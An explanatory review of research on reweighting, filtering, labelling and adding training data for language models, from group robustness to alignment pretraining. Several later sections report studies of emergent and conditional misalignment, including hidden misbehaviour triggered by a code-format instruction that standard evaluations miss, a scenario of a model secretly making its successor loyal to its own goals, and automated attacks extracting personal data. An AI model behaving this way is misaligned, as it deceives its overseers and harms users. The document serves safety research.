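Removing data is also risky. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes in the bird task by removing photographs of land birds, which outnumbered water birds by more than three to one. This also removed most of the few photographs of land birds over water, and the network did worse on that group.

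Upsampling makes training less noisy than loss weighting does, but its effect also fades. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognise toxic online comments, with almost eight non-toxic comments for every toxic one. Whether they upsampled the toxic comments or weighted their loss, accuracy on the worst group fell during long training until it was no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on a small group of toxic comments that were repeated far more often, or weighted far more heavily, than the rest. Well-timed early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse, and so did removing only some of the larger class before upsampling the smaller one. Combining partial removal with upsampling gave the best results on the birds and the comments.

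### Faster learning, same end point

Weights that do not affect the final model can still help early in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, attribute this benefit to the order in which a network learns. They trained a small network to recognise four handwritten digits from MNIST, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to each digit's frequency, it improved on all four together and had learned them by about step 70.

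To explain this, they analysed a simplified model with a squared-error loss. In this model, the time needed to learn to tell two classes apart is inversely proportional to the strength of that distinction in the labels, which grows with the square root of the number of examples. If common distinctions have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, the network therefore learns them about $\sqrt R$ times as fast. This suggests giving rare examples $\sqrt R$ times the weight, instead of the usual $R$ times. For the 100-against-10 case, that is a weight of about 3.2 instead of 10.

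According to their formulas, the unweighted model in this case takes 3.2 times as long to learn the last distinction as the first. With square-root weights it takes only 1.13 times as long, and the ratio stays below 1.42 however scarce the rare classes are. But both versions end with the same predictions, because the model has enough parameters to match every label. Square-root weights are also less extreme, and other researchers had already found that they work well in practice. Survey statisticians can't use them to speed up learning, because a weighted average isn't learned gradually.

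### When the model has few parameters to train

Developers sometimes freeze most of a trained network and retrain only its last layer on a small extra dataset. The last layer may then have too few parameters to fit every example, so the weights keep their effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weights for this situation. Let $\pi_+$ be the rare class's share of the data, $\pi_-$ the common class's share and $\delta$ the number of parameters per example. With a squared-error loss and bell-shaped data, the weight on the rare class that makes the two classes' error rates equal is

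$$\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}.$$

The first term is the usual importance weight, and the second corrects for the number of parameters. If the rare class is 20% of the data, the usual weight is 4. The best weight is 7 with 0.2 parameters per example and 13 with 0.3. At 0.4 or more, no weight is large enough to make the error rates equal. A developer who uses the usual weight may therefore see too little effect well before the model is large enough to fit every training example.

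Weighting also works better than removing data here, because a model that cannot memorise its examples benefits from having more of them. Sagawa and colleagues found the reverse in large networks. For one of Stromberg and colleagues' simulated settings, with a weight of 7, their formulas give a worst-class error of about 5.5% with weighting and about 9.1% after removing enough of the common class to balance the data.

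The formula worked on photographs only after Stromberg and colleagues replaced the number of parameters with the number of directions in which the data varied substantially, which was two or three. It then matched the general pattern that smaller datasets need larger weights, but it did not predict the best weight exactly.

### What carries over to language models

These proofs and most of the experiments concern classifiers, so applying them to language models that generate text is largely extrapolation. Whether weights keep their effect depends largely on whether the model can fit its training data. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), developers of early large language models mostly used each pretraining text once. They now repeat some text, but plain repetition brings diminishing returns after about four passes. A model trained this way does not fit every example, so weights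 on pretraining text should keep their effect.

Text also differs from image data because the same context can be followed by different words, while an image usually has only one label. In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, Thrampoulidis (2024) gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which different documents might continue with "doctor" or "lawyer". No model can give both words a probability of 1, and the loss is lowest when the probabilities match the words' frequencies. If the two words were equally common but the documents with "doctor" had three times the weight, the best fit would be 75% "doctor", however long training lasted. Thrampoulidis analysed frequencies in linear models and did not test weights, so applying the result to weights is an inference.

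Fine-tuning is more like the image experiments, because the data often contains only one answer to each prompt and a model can learn a small set almost perfectly. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to problems, keeping the number of updates fixed. After one pass over 51,200 solutions, the model's top prediction for the next token was right 76% of the time on a sample of the training data. This rose to 98% after 16 passes over 3,200 solutions and to 100% after 32 passes over 1,600. Weights on individual examples could lose their effect in the longer runs. A run of three or four passes would probably end before that happened, since the image classifiers' predictions began to converge only long after they had fitted the training data.

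The same reasoning applies to preference pairs. DPO uses a logistic loss on each pair, with a margin that measures how much training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer. If several raters judge the same pair and disagree, their weights should have a lasting effect. But participants in PRISM rated answers in their own conversations, so a large enough model could fit nearly every pair, whatever the raters' weights. The Soft Panel's two passes were probably too few for this to happen. In a longer run, training only on a chosen panel's ratings, as the Hard Panel did, might change the model more reliably than weighting the raters.

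*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) comes closer to a direct test in language models that generate text. It used four open-weight models and selected the training examples estimated to have the most influence on a behaviour, such as refusing unsafe requests. Rewriting the responses in those examples changed the behaviour more strongly and persistently than reweighting them. The max-margin account would predict this, because rewriting a response changes what the model has to fit, while reweighting it does not. But the result does not prove that the effect of the weights faded, since a small set of examples may have too little influence to change a model's behaviour even early in training.

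## Pretraining on text scored for harm: removing, downweighting or labelling it

Weights on pretraining text should keep their effect, so a developer who has scored the text for harm can give the most harmful text a lower weight. The developer can also remove that text, or keep it at full weight and label it as harmful. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared these options in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using small models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

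The experiments covered three tasks. For toxicity, a classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that each sentence was toxic. For personal data, a program counted names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details per character of text. For code, another program counted violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide, per character. In each task, the score $R$ is the negative of that probability or rate, so flawless text scores zero and all other text scores below zero.

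### One score, six training objectives

In the table, $x$ is a sentence or a line of code, $x_j$ is its $j$-th token, and $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given the text before it.

| Objective | Loss on $x$ |
|---|---|
| Standard training | $-\log\pi(x)$ |
| Filtering | $-\log\pi(x)$ if the document's average score is above a threshold $t$, otherwise 0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | $-e^{R(x)/\beta}\log\pi(x)$ |
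| Advantage-weighted regression | $-\sum_j e^{(R(x)-V_j)/\beta}\log\pi(x_j)$ |
| Unlikelihood | $-\log\pi(x)$ if $R(x)>t$, otherwise $-\alpha\sum_j\log(1-\pi(x_j))$ |
| Conditional training | $-\log\pi(c,x)$, where the label $c$ is "good" if $R(x)\ge t$ and "bad" otherwise |

Korbak and colleagues kept the number of training tokens fixed, so the filtered model read the remaining documents more than once.

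The two regression methods are forms of loss weighting that come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Reward-weighted regression gives each sentence a weight that grows exponentially with its score. Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts $V_j$, the score the model predicts at that point in the text, so the weight depends on whether the sentence is better or worse than expected. The model learns to predict this score during the same training run.

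Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of bad text with a loss term scaled by a constant $\alpha$. The term reaches its minimum when the probability is zero, so its effect on the model fades as the bad text becomes unlikely. A negative weight on the ordinary loss would also lower the probability, but it would never stop doing so, because $-\log\pi$ grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

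Conditional training leaves every weight at 1 and adds a "good" or "bad" label before each sentence. To generate text, the developer prompts the model with the "good" label and prevents it from producing the "bad" one. A model that had learned the labels perfectly would then write as if the bad sentences had a weight of zero, even though it had learned vocabulary and facts from them.

### Why exponential weights can become extreme

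In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) derived the exponential by looking for the behaviour that earns the highest average reward while staying within a set distance of the behaviour in the data. The solution multiplies the probability of each action in the data by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the advantage (the reward minus the expected reward), and rescales the results to add up to 1. The constant $\beta$, called the temperature, sets the penalty for departing from the data. The weights are nearly equal at a high temperature and concentrate on the best examples as it falls.

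With reward weighting, the ratio between the weights of two examples is

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2}=e^{(R_1-R_2)/\beta},$$

so halving $\beta$ squares the ratio. The table shows what happens to 1,000 examples with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| $\beta$ | Weight at score 1, relative to score 0 | Effective sample size | Share of total weight held by the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 999 | 1.1% |
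| 1 | 2.7 | 924 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 762 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 395 | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 200 | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | $2.7\times10^{43}$ | 20 | 63% |

For evenly spread scores, the effective sample size is about $2\beta n\tanh(1/2\beta)$, which is close to $2\beta n$ when $\beta$ is 0.2 or less. In that range, halving the temperature $\beta$ roughly halves the effective sample size.

Other distributions of scores can give very different results at the same temperature. Suppose 950 sentences are clean and score 0, and 50 are toxic and score −1. At $\beta=0.1$ the toxic sentences have almost no weight and the effective sample size is 950, so the weighting has almost the same effect as removing them. If instead 999 sentences score 0 and one scores 1, still at $\beta=0.1$, that one sentence has 96% of the total weight and the effective sample size is 1.1. Low temperatures are therefore dangerous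 when the highest scores are rare. High scores are often rare in reinforcement learning, and Peng and colleagues capped their weights because a few occasionally grew large enough to make the gradients explode.

Korbak and colleagues did not describe a cap on the weights. They tried several temperatures for each task and kept the one that best combined clean output with general ability. For toxicity, the chosen temperature was 1 for both regression methods. Since the scores ran from −1 to 0, a clean sentence could have at most 2.7 times the weight of a toxic one in reward-weighted regression. For personal data and code, the temperature for reward-weighted regression was 10, which made the weights almost equal. For example, a 100-character sentence with two pieces of personal data scored −0.02, so its weight was $e^{-0.002}$, or 0.998, compared with 1 for a clean sentence.

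### What worked in 2023

Conditional training did best overall. Samples from the standard model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 on the Detoxify classifier, compared with 0.0011 for samples from the conditional model, a drop of 92%. Detoxify also supplied the training labels, so the test was not an independent check.

The table also gives results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The models were trained further on each test before being scored on it. A model with no pretraining scored 53.4.

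| Objective | Effect on undesirable output | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | Largest cut for toxicity and personal data | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Largest cut for code, second largest for the others | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | Large cut for toxicity, small for the others | 68.8 | 72.9 |
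| Advantage-weighted regression | Small cut | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Small cut | 58.2 | 70.1 |

On personal data and code, filtering moved the model's predictions further from those of GPT-3, a much more capable model, than any other method did. This drawback does not appear in GLUE scores.

The regression methods made only small cuts, as expected from such mild weights. The lowest possible weight in the toxicity task under reward-weighted regression is 0.37, which can reduce the share of fully toxic sentences by at most 63%. A lower temperature would have made the method more like filtering, which worked well. But Korbak and colleagues chose the temperatures based on their results, so any lower ones they tried must have done worse overall.

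The poor GLUE scores of the two regression methods on toxicity may be due more to batch size than to the weights. After tuning, Korbak and colleagues trained these two models with batches 16 times as large as the others', so the models received a sixteenth as many updates from the same number of tokens. On personal data, all six methods used the same batch size, and both regression models scored close to the standard one. The poor scores are therefore weak evidence against reweighting in general.

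The evidence for starting early is stronger. In the personal-data task, the misalignment score was 0.0013 with labels throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with labels in only the second half, and 0.0023 with labels in only the last tenth. Models trained with labels throughout also resisted attack better. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that would bring out personal data, and it needed ten rounds to get as much from the fully labelled model as it got in one round from a model labelled late. But the attacks kept improving through all ten rounds, so none of the models was safe.

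### Labels in larger models

Labelling also works for models much larger than those of 2023, at least when the labels rate the quality of text. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate documents for writing, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, then put a label from "low" to "high", or a short written critique, in front of each document. A model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch with labels on its mathematics and code, averaged 48.7 on a set of tests, against 43.1 without labels. In some tests, labelled training reached the same score with 2.8 times less computation, even after counting the computation used for the ratings. The gains were only 0.8 to 1.7 points in fine-tuning, where the data was already well selected and so varied less in quality. None of these experiments measured harm. *Language Models Can Learn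 from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) applies the same idea after pretraining, with written feedback in place of a numerical reward.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of it. After ordinary safety training, nearly all the models refused harmful requests. Differences appeared after further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which is known to weaken refusals. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after this fine-tuning.

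| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| All the raw text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Adding moral education based on the same text | 20.0% |
| Adding tags inside harmful text | About 8% |

Maini and colleagues tagged harmful passages by inserting a special marker at random places, amounting to 5% of the passages' length. While the model writes, software can check how likely the marker is to come next and drop the continuations that make the marker most likely. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only in fine-tuning, about 30% of requests succeeded.

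Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that never sees harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% does not prove this, because keeping only the safest text also removes a lot of ordinary information. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) controlled for this in a study of very small models. Dropping the 3.4% of sentences that were toxic reduced the model's social bias considerably and its performance slightly. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences reduced performance equally but bias less. Rewriting the toxic sentences with a language model barely reduced bias, which is the opposite of what Maini and colleagues found for attacks. Whether removal helps may therefore depend on which harm the developer measures.

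In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, training 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. They used the same safety classifier and treated documents scoring 3 or more as harmful. These documents made up 5.5% of the tokens. For the filtered model, they kept the harmful documents in the training batches but multiplied the loss on each of those documents' tokens by zero. They trained another model on the harmful documents in full, adding to each a short comment in the voice of an assistant that judges the text by a written set of values. They also added comments to an equal amount of harmless text.

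The model trained with comments followed the written values better than the filtered one, chose the misaligned option less often in moral dilemmas and was harder to trick into answering harmful requests. Comments throughout pretraining lowered the misalignment rate by 19 percentage points more than comments in midtraining alone, although comments in midtraining were enough to make the model harder to trick. In a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, the difference in misalignment rate was only about 4 points. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also finds a benefit from starting safety interventions in the first fifth of pretraining.

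A comment does more than a label because it adds an example of good judgment that is missing from the filtered model's training data. The benefit shrank when the assistant's later training examples did not match the voice of the comments. These results favour keeping harmful text with an explanation over removing it, but they do not show how much a label alone would have helped.

### Toxic text that made correction easier

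In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on web pages mixed with unlabelled toxic posts from the internet forum 4chan. The web pages were about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and raised the proportion of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. They then applied several corrections and measured the toxicity of the models' writing, on a scale from 0 to 100, using two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts.

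| Correction | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean data | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

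Without correction, training on 4chan posts made the model more toxic. With any of the corrections, the model trained on them was less toxic than the clean model. Steering worked best when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the training data. Above that, toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

Steering changes a model's internal signals while the model writes. Li and colleagues find the direction in those signals that best separates toxic from harmless text, then push the signals towards the harmless side. They argue that a model which has seen little toxic text mixes its representation of toxicity with those of unrelated ideas, so pushing against toxicity also disturbs those ideas. In a toy model, the representation of a rare pattern became more distinct as the pattern's frequency increased. In the language models, simple classifiers using the internal signals recognised toxic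 text about one percentage point more accurately when the training data included 4chan.

The table somewhat overstates the benefit of the toxic data, because strong steering damaged general predictions more in the model trained with 4chan data. That model's loss on ordinary web text rose to 3.23, against 2.88 for the clean model. Medium steering gave it a loss of 2.85, which makes for a fairer comparison with the strongly steered clean model. At that setting, it scored 8.2 on ToxiGen, still far below the clean model's 19.8, but 14.3 on Real Toxicity Prompts, slightly above the clean model's 13.3. The DPO result does not have this problem, since the two models' losses were almost equal.

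Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data is more toxic than the clean model, and a developer who releases its parameters cannot make others apply the steering. Attacks that search automatically for harmful prompts succeeded 82% of the time against the unsteered model with 4chan data and 80% of the time against the unsteered clean model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 38.5% and 46%, respectively.

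### Good data that hides the harmful data

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to test whether it is enough to outweigh the harmful text left in the data with good text. They built on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, starts to behave badly in general. It may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

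They first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. In one version, 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% were safe recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. It gave one 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

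The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the model the same general questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a string of Python code.

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
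| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who ran only the standard questions would have approved all four models. In GPT-4o, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly changed the result in code format.

The training loss suggests why. Suppose that $h$ harmful and $g$ good examples begin with the same kind of context, and that each harmful one has weight $w$. The loss is lowest when the model behaves harmfully in that context with probability

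$$p=\frac{wh}{wh+g}.$$

If a context has 20 harmful and 80 good examples, giving the harmful ones a weight of 0.1 lowers $p$, their share of the total weight, from 20% to 2.4%. But if every example with that context is harmful, the number of good examples, $g$, is zero and $p$ is 1 for any positive weight. All the fish recipes were poisonous, so adding safe recipes without fish would not lower $p$ for fish recipes. By this reasoning, the developer has to remove the poisonous recipes or add safe ones that contain fish. The formula covers only the contexts in the training data, and does not predict how far the behaviour spreads to others, such as questions about fishing trips.

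Training on good data after bad data worked better than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. The rate of misaligned answers in code format fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate on the standard questions.

They also tested inoculation prompting, which resembles conditional training. It labels each harmful training example with an instruction that explains the behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. GPT-4.1 then behaved well without an instruction, but innocent instructions, such as a request to be as truthful as possible, brought some of the misalignment back. A label can therefore separate harmful behaviour from normal use, but differently worded instructions can still trigger that behaviour. The misalignment was weaker when the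 model had written its own training examples or when the examples included written reasoning.

These were small fine-tuning experiments, and the researchers knew which contexts to try. Pretraining data is far more varied, so good and harmful text share many more contexts. The labels that Korbak and colleagues used also appeared throughout that data, before both good and bad sentences. The same rates may therefore not occur in pretraining. But the experiments still undermine safety claims based only on standard questions, and some of the evidence for labelling is of this kind.

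### Removing harmful text or keeping it labelled

The best choice depends partly on whether the danger is what the model knows or how it behaves. A model trained on labelled text can still learn how to make a weapon, and anyone who controls it can ask for the "bad" kind of text. Removing the harmful text protects better against this. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, and its strongest filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Combined with later safeguards, this filter gave the best resistance then known to further training meant to restore the removed knowledge.

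*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. Removing a capability made it easier to teach the model to refuse related requests, which is the opposite of what Li and colleagues found about later correction. Both results may be right, since this paper concerns specialist knowledge and Li and colleagues' concerns a tone that appears in all kinds of text. The paper describes filtering as the safer option while later safeguards remain weak. It suggests that a developer could give the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one, because the developer can train the missing material back in at reasonable cost.

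It is harder to benefit from removing insults, cruelty and deception, because an assistant has to recognise them to respond well. For such text, the results of Korbak, Maini, Minder and their colleagues favour keeping at least some of it, with labels or explanations. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that filtering out discussion of misaligned AI helped less than adding documents about well-behaved AI, which suggests using a mixture of methods, with removal for especially harmful material. Developers still filter pretraining text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data at this stage and leaving most other safety training until later.

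Filtering and labelling both depend on the classifier, but its mistakes affect them differently. If it wrongly flags a medical page, filtering removes the page, while under labelling the model still learns from it and only becomes less likely to write that way. If it misses a harmful page, filtering leaves the page in as ordinary text, while labelling marks it "good" and teaches the model to produce similar text when asked for "good" text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found both kinds of mistake when people reviewed such systems' decisions. The pretraining filters missed an advertisement for cannabis sweets, and the reviewers wanted to keep 76 sentences because they contained practical advice, some of it about health.

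## Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Language models learn from a lot of text about AI, including plots of films about murderous computers and research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. When a model later acts as an AI assistant, it may draw on these descriptions to predict how an assistant behaves. Researchers call the harmful version of this effect self-fulfilling misalignment. A developer can try to prevent it by removing these descriptions or by adding documents about well-behaved AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models from scratch to compare the two approaches.

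### Four versions of the training data

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained on 50 billion tokens of longer and better text. The main comparison used four versions of the data.

| Version | Change to the data |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None |
| Filtered | Most text about AI removed, and other text repeated to fill the gap |
| Misaligned documents | 5.5 billion tokens added about AI systems that behave badly |
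| Aligned documents | 5.5 billion tokens added about AI systems that behave well |

The keyword filter excluded any document that mentioned certain names, such as OpenAI or HAL 9000, or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". It removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including many harmless articles about machine learning. The added documents made up only about 1% of the tokens in the last two versions.

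To measure misalignment, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developer's specification or, secretly, to the model's own goals. Claude based 2,671 scenarios on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 on a textbook. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which a model picks the misaligned action. Small models often pick whichever option comes first, so the researchers presented every scenario with the actions in both orders and in four wordings.

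The article scenarios were also used to produce the added documents. For each scenario, other language models wrote an average of 2,815 documents in which an AI in a similar situation acts well and 2,780 in which it acts badly. These included news articles, lecture transcripts, research papers and science fiction. Many of the aligned documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action, and explain why it chose the aligned one. No documents were based on the textbook scenarios.

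### Misalignment before and after post-training

After midtraining, all the models went through the same post-training, which consisted of 2.15 million example conversations, then DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received added documents only late, during midtraining or in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens at the end. These late versions used about 500 million tokens of added documents, a tenth as many as the others. The table gives misalignment rates.

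| Version | Articles, before post-training | Textbook, before | Articles, after post-training | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Aligned, extra stage only | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15% | 13% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
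| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misaligned, extra stage only | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |

Adding aligned documents worked much better than filtering. Doing both brought the rate on the article questions down to 4% before post-training, but after post-training it was no better than adding the documents alone (16% against 13%). A developer who adds the documents may therefore gain little from also filtering, which is harder.

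Post-training narrowed the differences but did not remove them. On the article questions, it also raised the rates of the models trained on aligned documents, by 4 points for the one that got them throughout and by 14 to 18 points for the two that got them late. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples in post-training mostly covered people misusing a model, while the scenarios covered a model deceiving people or seeking power.

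The model given misaligned documents throughout training ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one. Similarly, toxic forum posts made later correction easier in Li, Chen and colleagues' experiments. But the models given misaligned documents only late in training still behaved worst of all, so a developer could not rely on this benefit.

The aligned documents clearly helped a small model with modest post-training. For comparison, OLMo 3, an open model of similar size, picked the misaligned action 15% of the time on the article questions without any such documents. Its developers used far more data and a longer post-training process, which Tice and colleagues based their own on. GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, picked the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, so these scenarios leave little room to measure whether the documents would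 help a leading model.

Adding the documents somewhat lowered general ability. The average score on seven standard tests was 49% for the unfiltered model, 45% with aligned documents throughout training and 47% with aligned documents added late. Most of the drop was in two tests of everyday science and physical reasoning, where scores fell by 11 points. The aligned content probably didn't cause the drop, since misaligned documents throughout training also lowered the average, to 46%. Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run for each version, at about $35,000 each, so some of these differences may be chance.

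### Millions of documents with equal weights

Adding new text of a chosen kind is a form of upsampling, so this experiment is a weighting scheme. Every added document counted once, as did the ordinary web pages, so the design effect by Kish's formula is 1. The added documents averaged roughly 740 tokens each, less than one 700-millionth of the training data, so a mistake in any one of them could hardly matter.

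But the formula looks only at the weights, and these documents were not independent of one another. Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview several people in each village, because neighbours tend to be alike. If every village supplies $m$ people and the correlation between neighbours' answers is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Each scenario is a cluster of 2,815 documents. If the correlation between documents in a cluster were only 0.1, a figure chosen for illustration, the 7.5 million aligned documents would be worth about 27,000 unrelated ones, a reduction by a factor of 282. If the documents about each scenario all taught exactly the same lesson, they would be worth 2,671, one per scenario. A badly conceived scenario, or a habit shared by the six language models that wrote the documents, could therefore have much more influence than the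 tiny individual weights suggest.

These clusters also resemble the test questions, so a model that has read nearly 3,000 documents about an AI in almost the same situation as a test question may simply have learned the answer. The textbook questions help check for this. The aligned documents lowered the rate on them from 40% to 6%, about as large a fall as on the article questions, so the model had learned something more general than a set of answers. The misaligned documents, when spread throughout training, raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the article questions but left it at 40% on the textbook ones.

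Even so, the textbook questions are fairly similar to the other questions. Claude wrote both sets in the same two-option format, and both concern dangers that AI-safety researchers discuss. The effect was weaker on a personality questionnaire. Before post-training, the model trained with aligned documents showed less Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered model, but hardly differed on the five broad traits that psychologists usually measure, such as agreeableness. Post-training removed most of the differences.

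### A stress test with two possible motives

A developer cannot show a model every situation it will face, so fine-tuning examples often fit several motives. An assistant that is polite in every example might value people or might only want approval. Some researchers hope that training a model on documents before fine-tuning will determine which motive it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

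*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works when the fine-tuning data is slightly flawed. The experiments use a fictional world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can follow either of two rules. The Charter excludes crews that lack the necessary skill or specialty or have already made three voyages that week, then favours the crew that has had the least work that year, with several tie-breakers and no regard for cost. The profit rule picks the cheapest crew. Because the world is fictional, a model cannot know the Charter from earlier training.

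The main experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters. Baines and colleagues midtrained one copy on memos, manuals and news stories about clerks who follow the Charter, another on similar documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a third on ordinary text. They then taught all three to do the clerk's job with 8,192 examples in which both rules lead to the same crew, and tested them on voyages where the rules lead to different crews. For the last two columns of the table, they replaced 164 of the training examples, or 2%, with ones in which the rules lead to different crews and the answer follows one of them.

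| Midtraining | Charter choices, no conflicting examples | With 164 examples for profit | With 164 examples for the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million tokens about the Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| 1 billion tokens about the Charter | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| Ordinary text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| 190 million tokens about profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the examples were neutral, the documents raised Charter choices from 37% to 90%. After 164 examples favoring profit, the figure was 13%, only 8 points higher than for the model trained without the documents. Using five times as many document tokens added another 4 points. In the last column, 164 examples favoring the Charter raised the model without Charter documents from 37% to 77%, three-quarters of the gain from 190 million tokens of documents.

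The documents about profit had a more lasting effect. In the model trained on them, 164 examples favoring the Charter lowered how often it chose the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. But this was the only clear case of resistance Baines and colleagues found, and smaller models with 12 and 27 billion parameters were as easily swayed as the Charter model.

A conversation would not have revealed the change. The two Charter models, with and without the 164 examples favoring profit, did equally well on a quiz about the Charter and were equally likely to recite it and to say that they preferred rules to profit. They differed only in their crew assignments, and the gap widened as the Charter's choice of crew became more expensive.

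### How much conflicting data was there?

The paper gives three token counts for the 164 examples: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000. It also gives a range of 300 to 1,200 tokens per example, so the total should be between 49,000 and 197,000. The lowest count is therefore slightly too small. The other two are possible and may agree, because each example was used twice, and about 85,000 tokens read twice comes to 170,000, which is close to the highest count.

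All three counts overstate the amount of direct teaching. During fine-tuning, the loss applies only to the model's answer, which is about 2% of each example. The rest lists the voyages and crews. The 164 examples contain perhaps 1,000 to 4,000 tokens of answers in total. The 190 million tokens of documents are 47.5 million tokens read four times, with an equal amount of ordinary text mixed in. By any count, the documents still had many thousands of times as many tokens as the answers that overrode them.

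The share of examples is misleading too. The conflicting examples made up 2% of the fine-tuning data, but the other 98% didn't show what to do when the rules disagree. As with the poisonous fish recipes, no examples showed the opposite, so the loss was lowest when the model always followed the conflicting examples.

Baines and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on a mixture with both kinds of conflict, in which 10% of the examples favoured the Charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were neutral. This too removed most of the effect of midtraining, for both the Charter and the profit documents.

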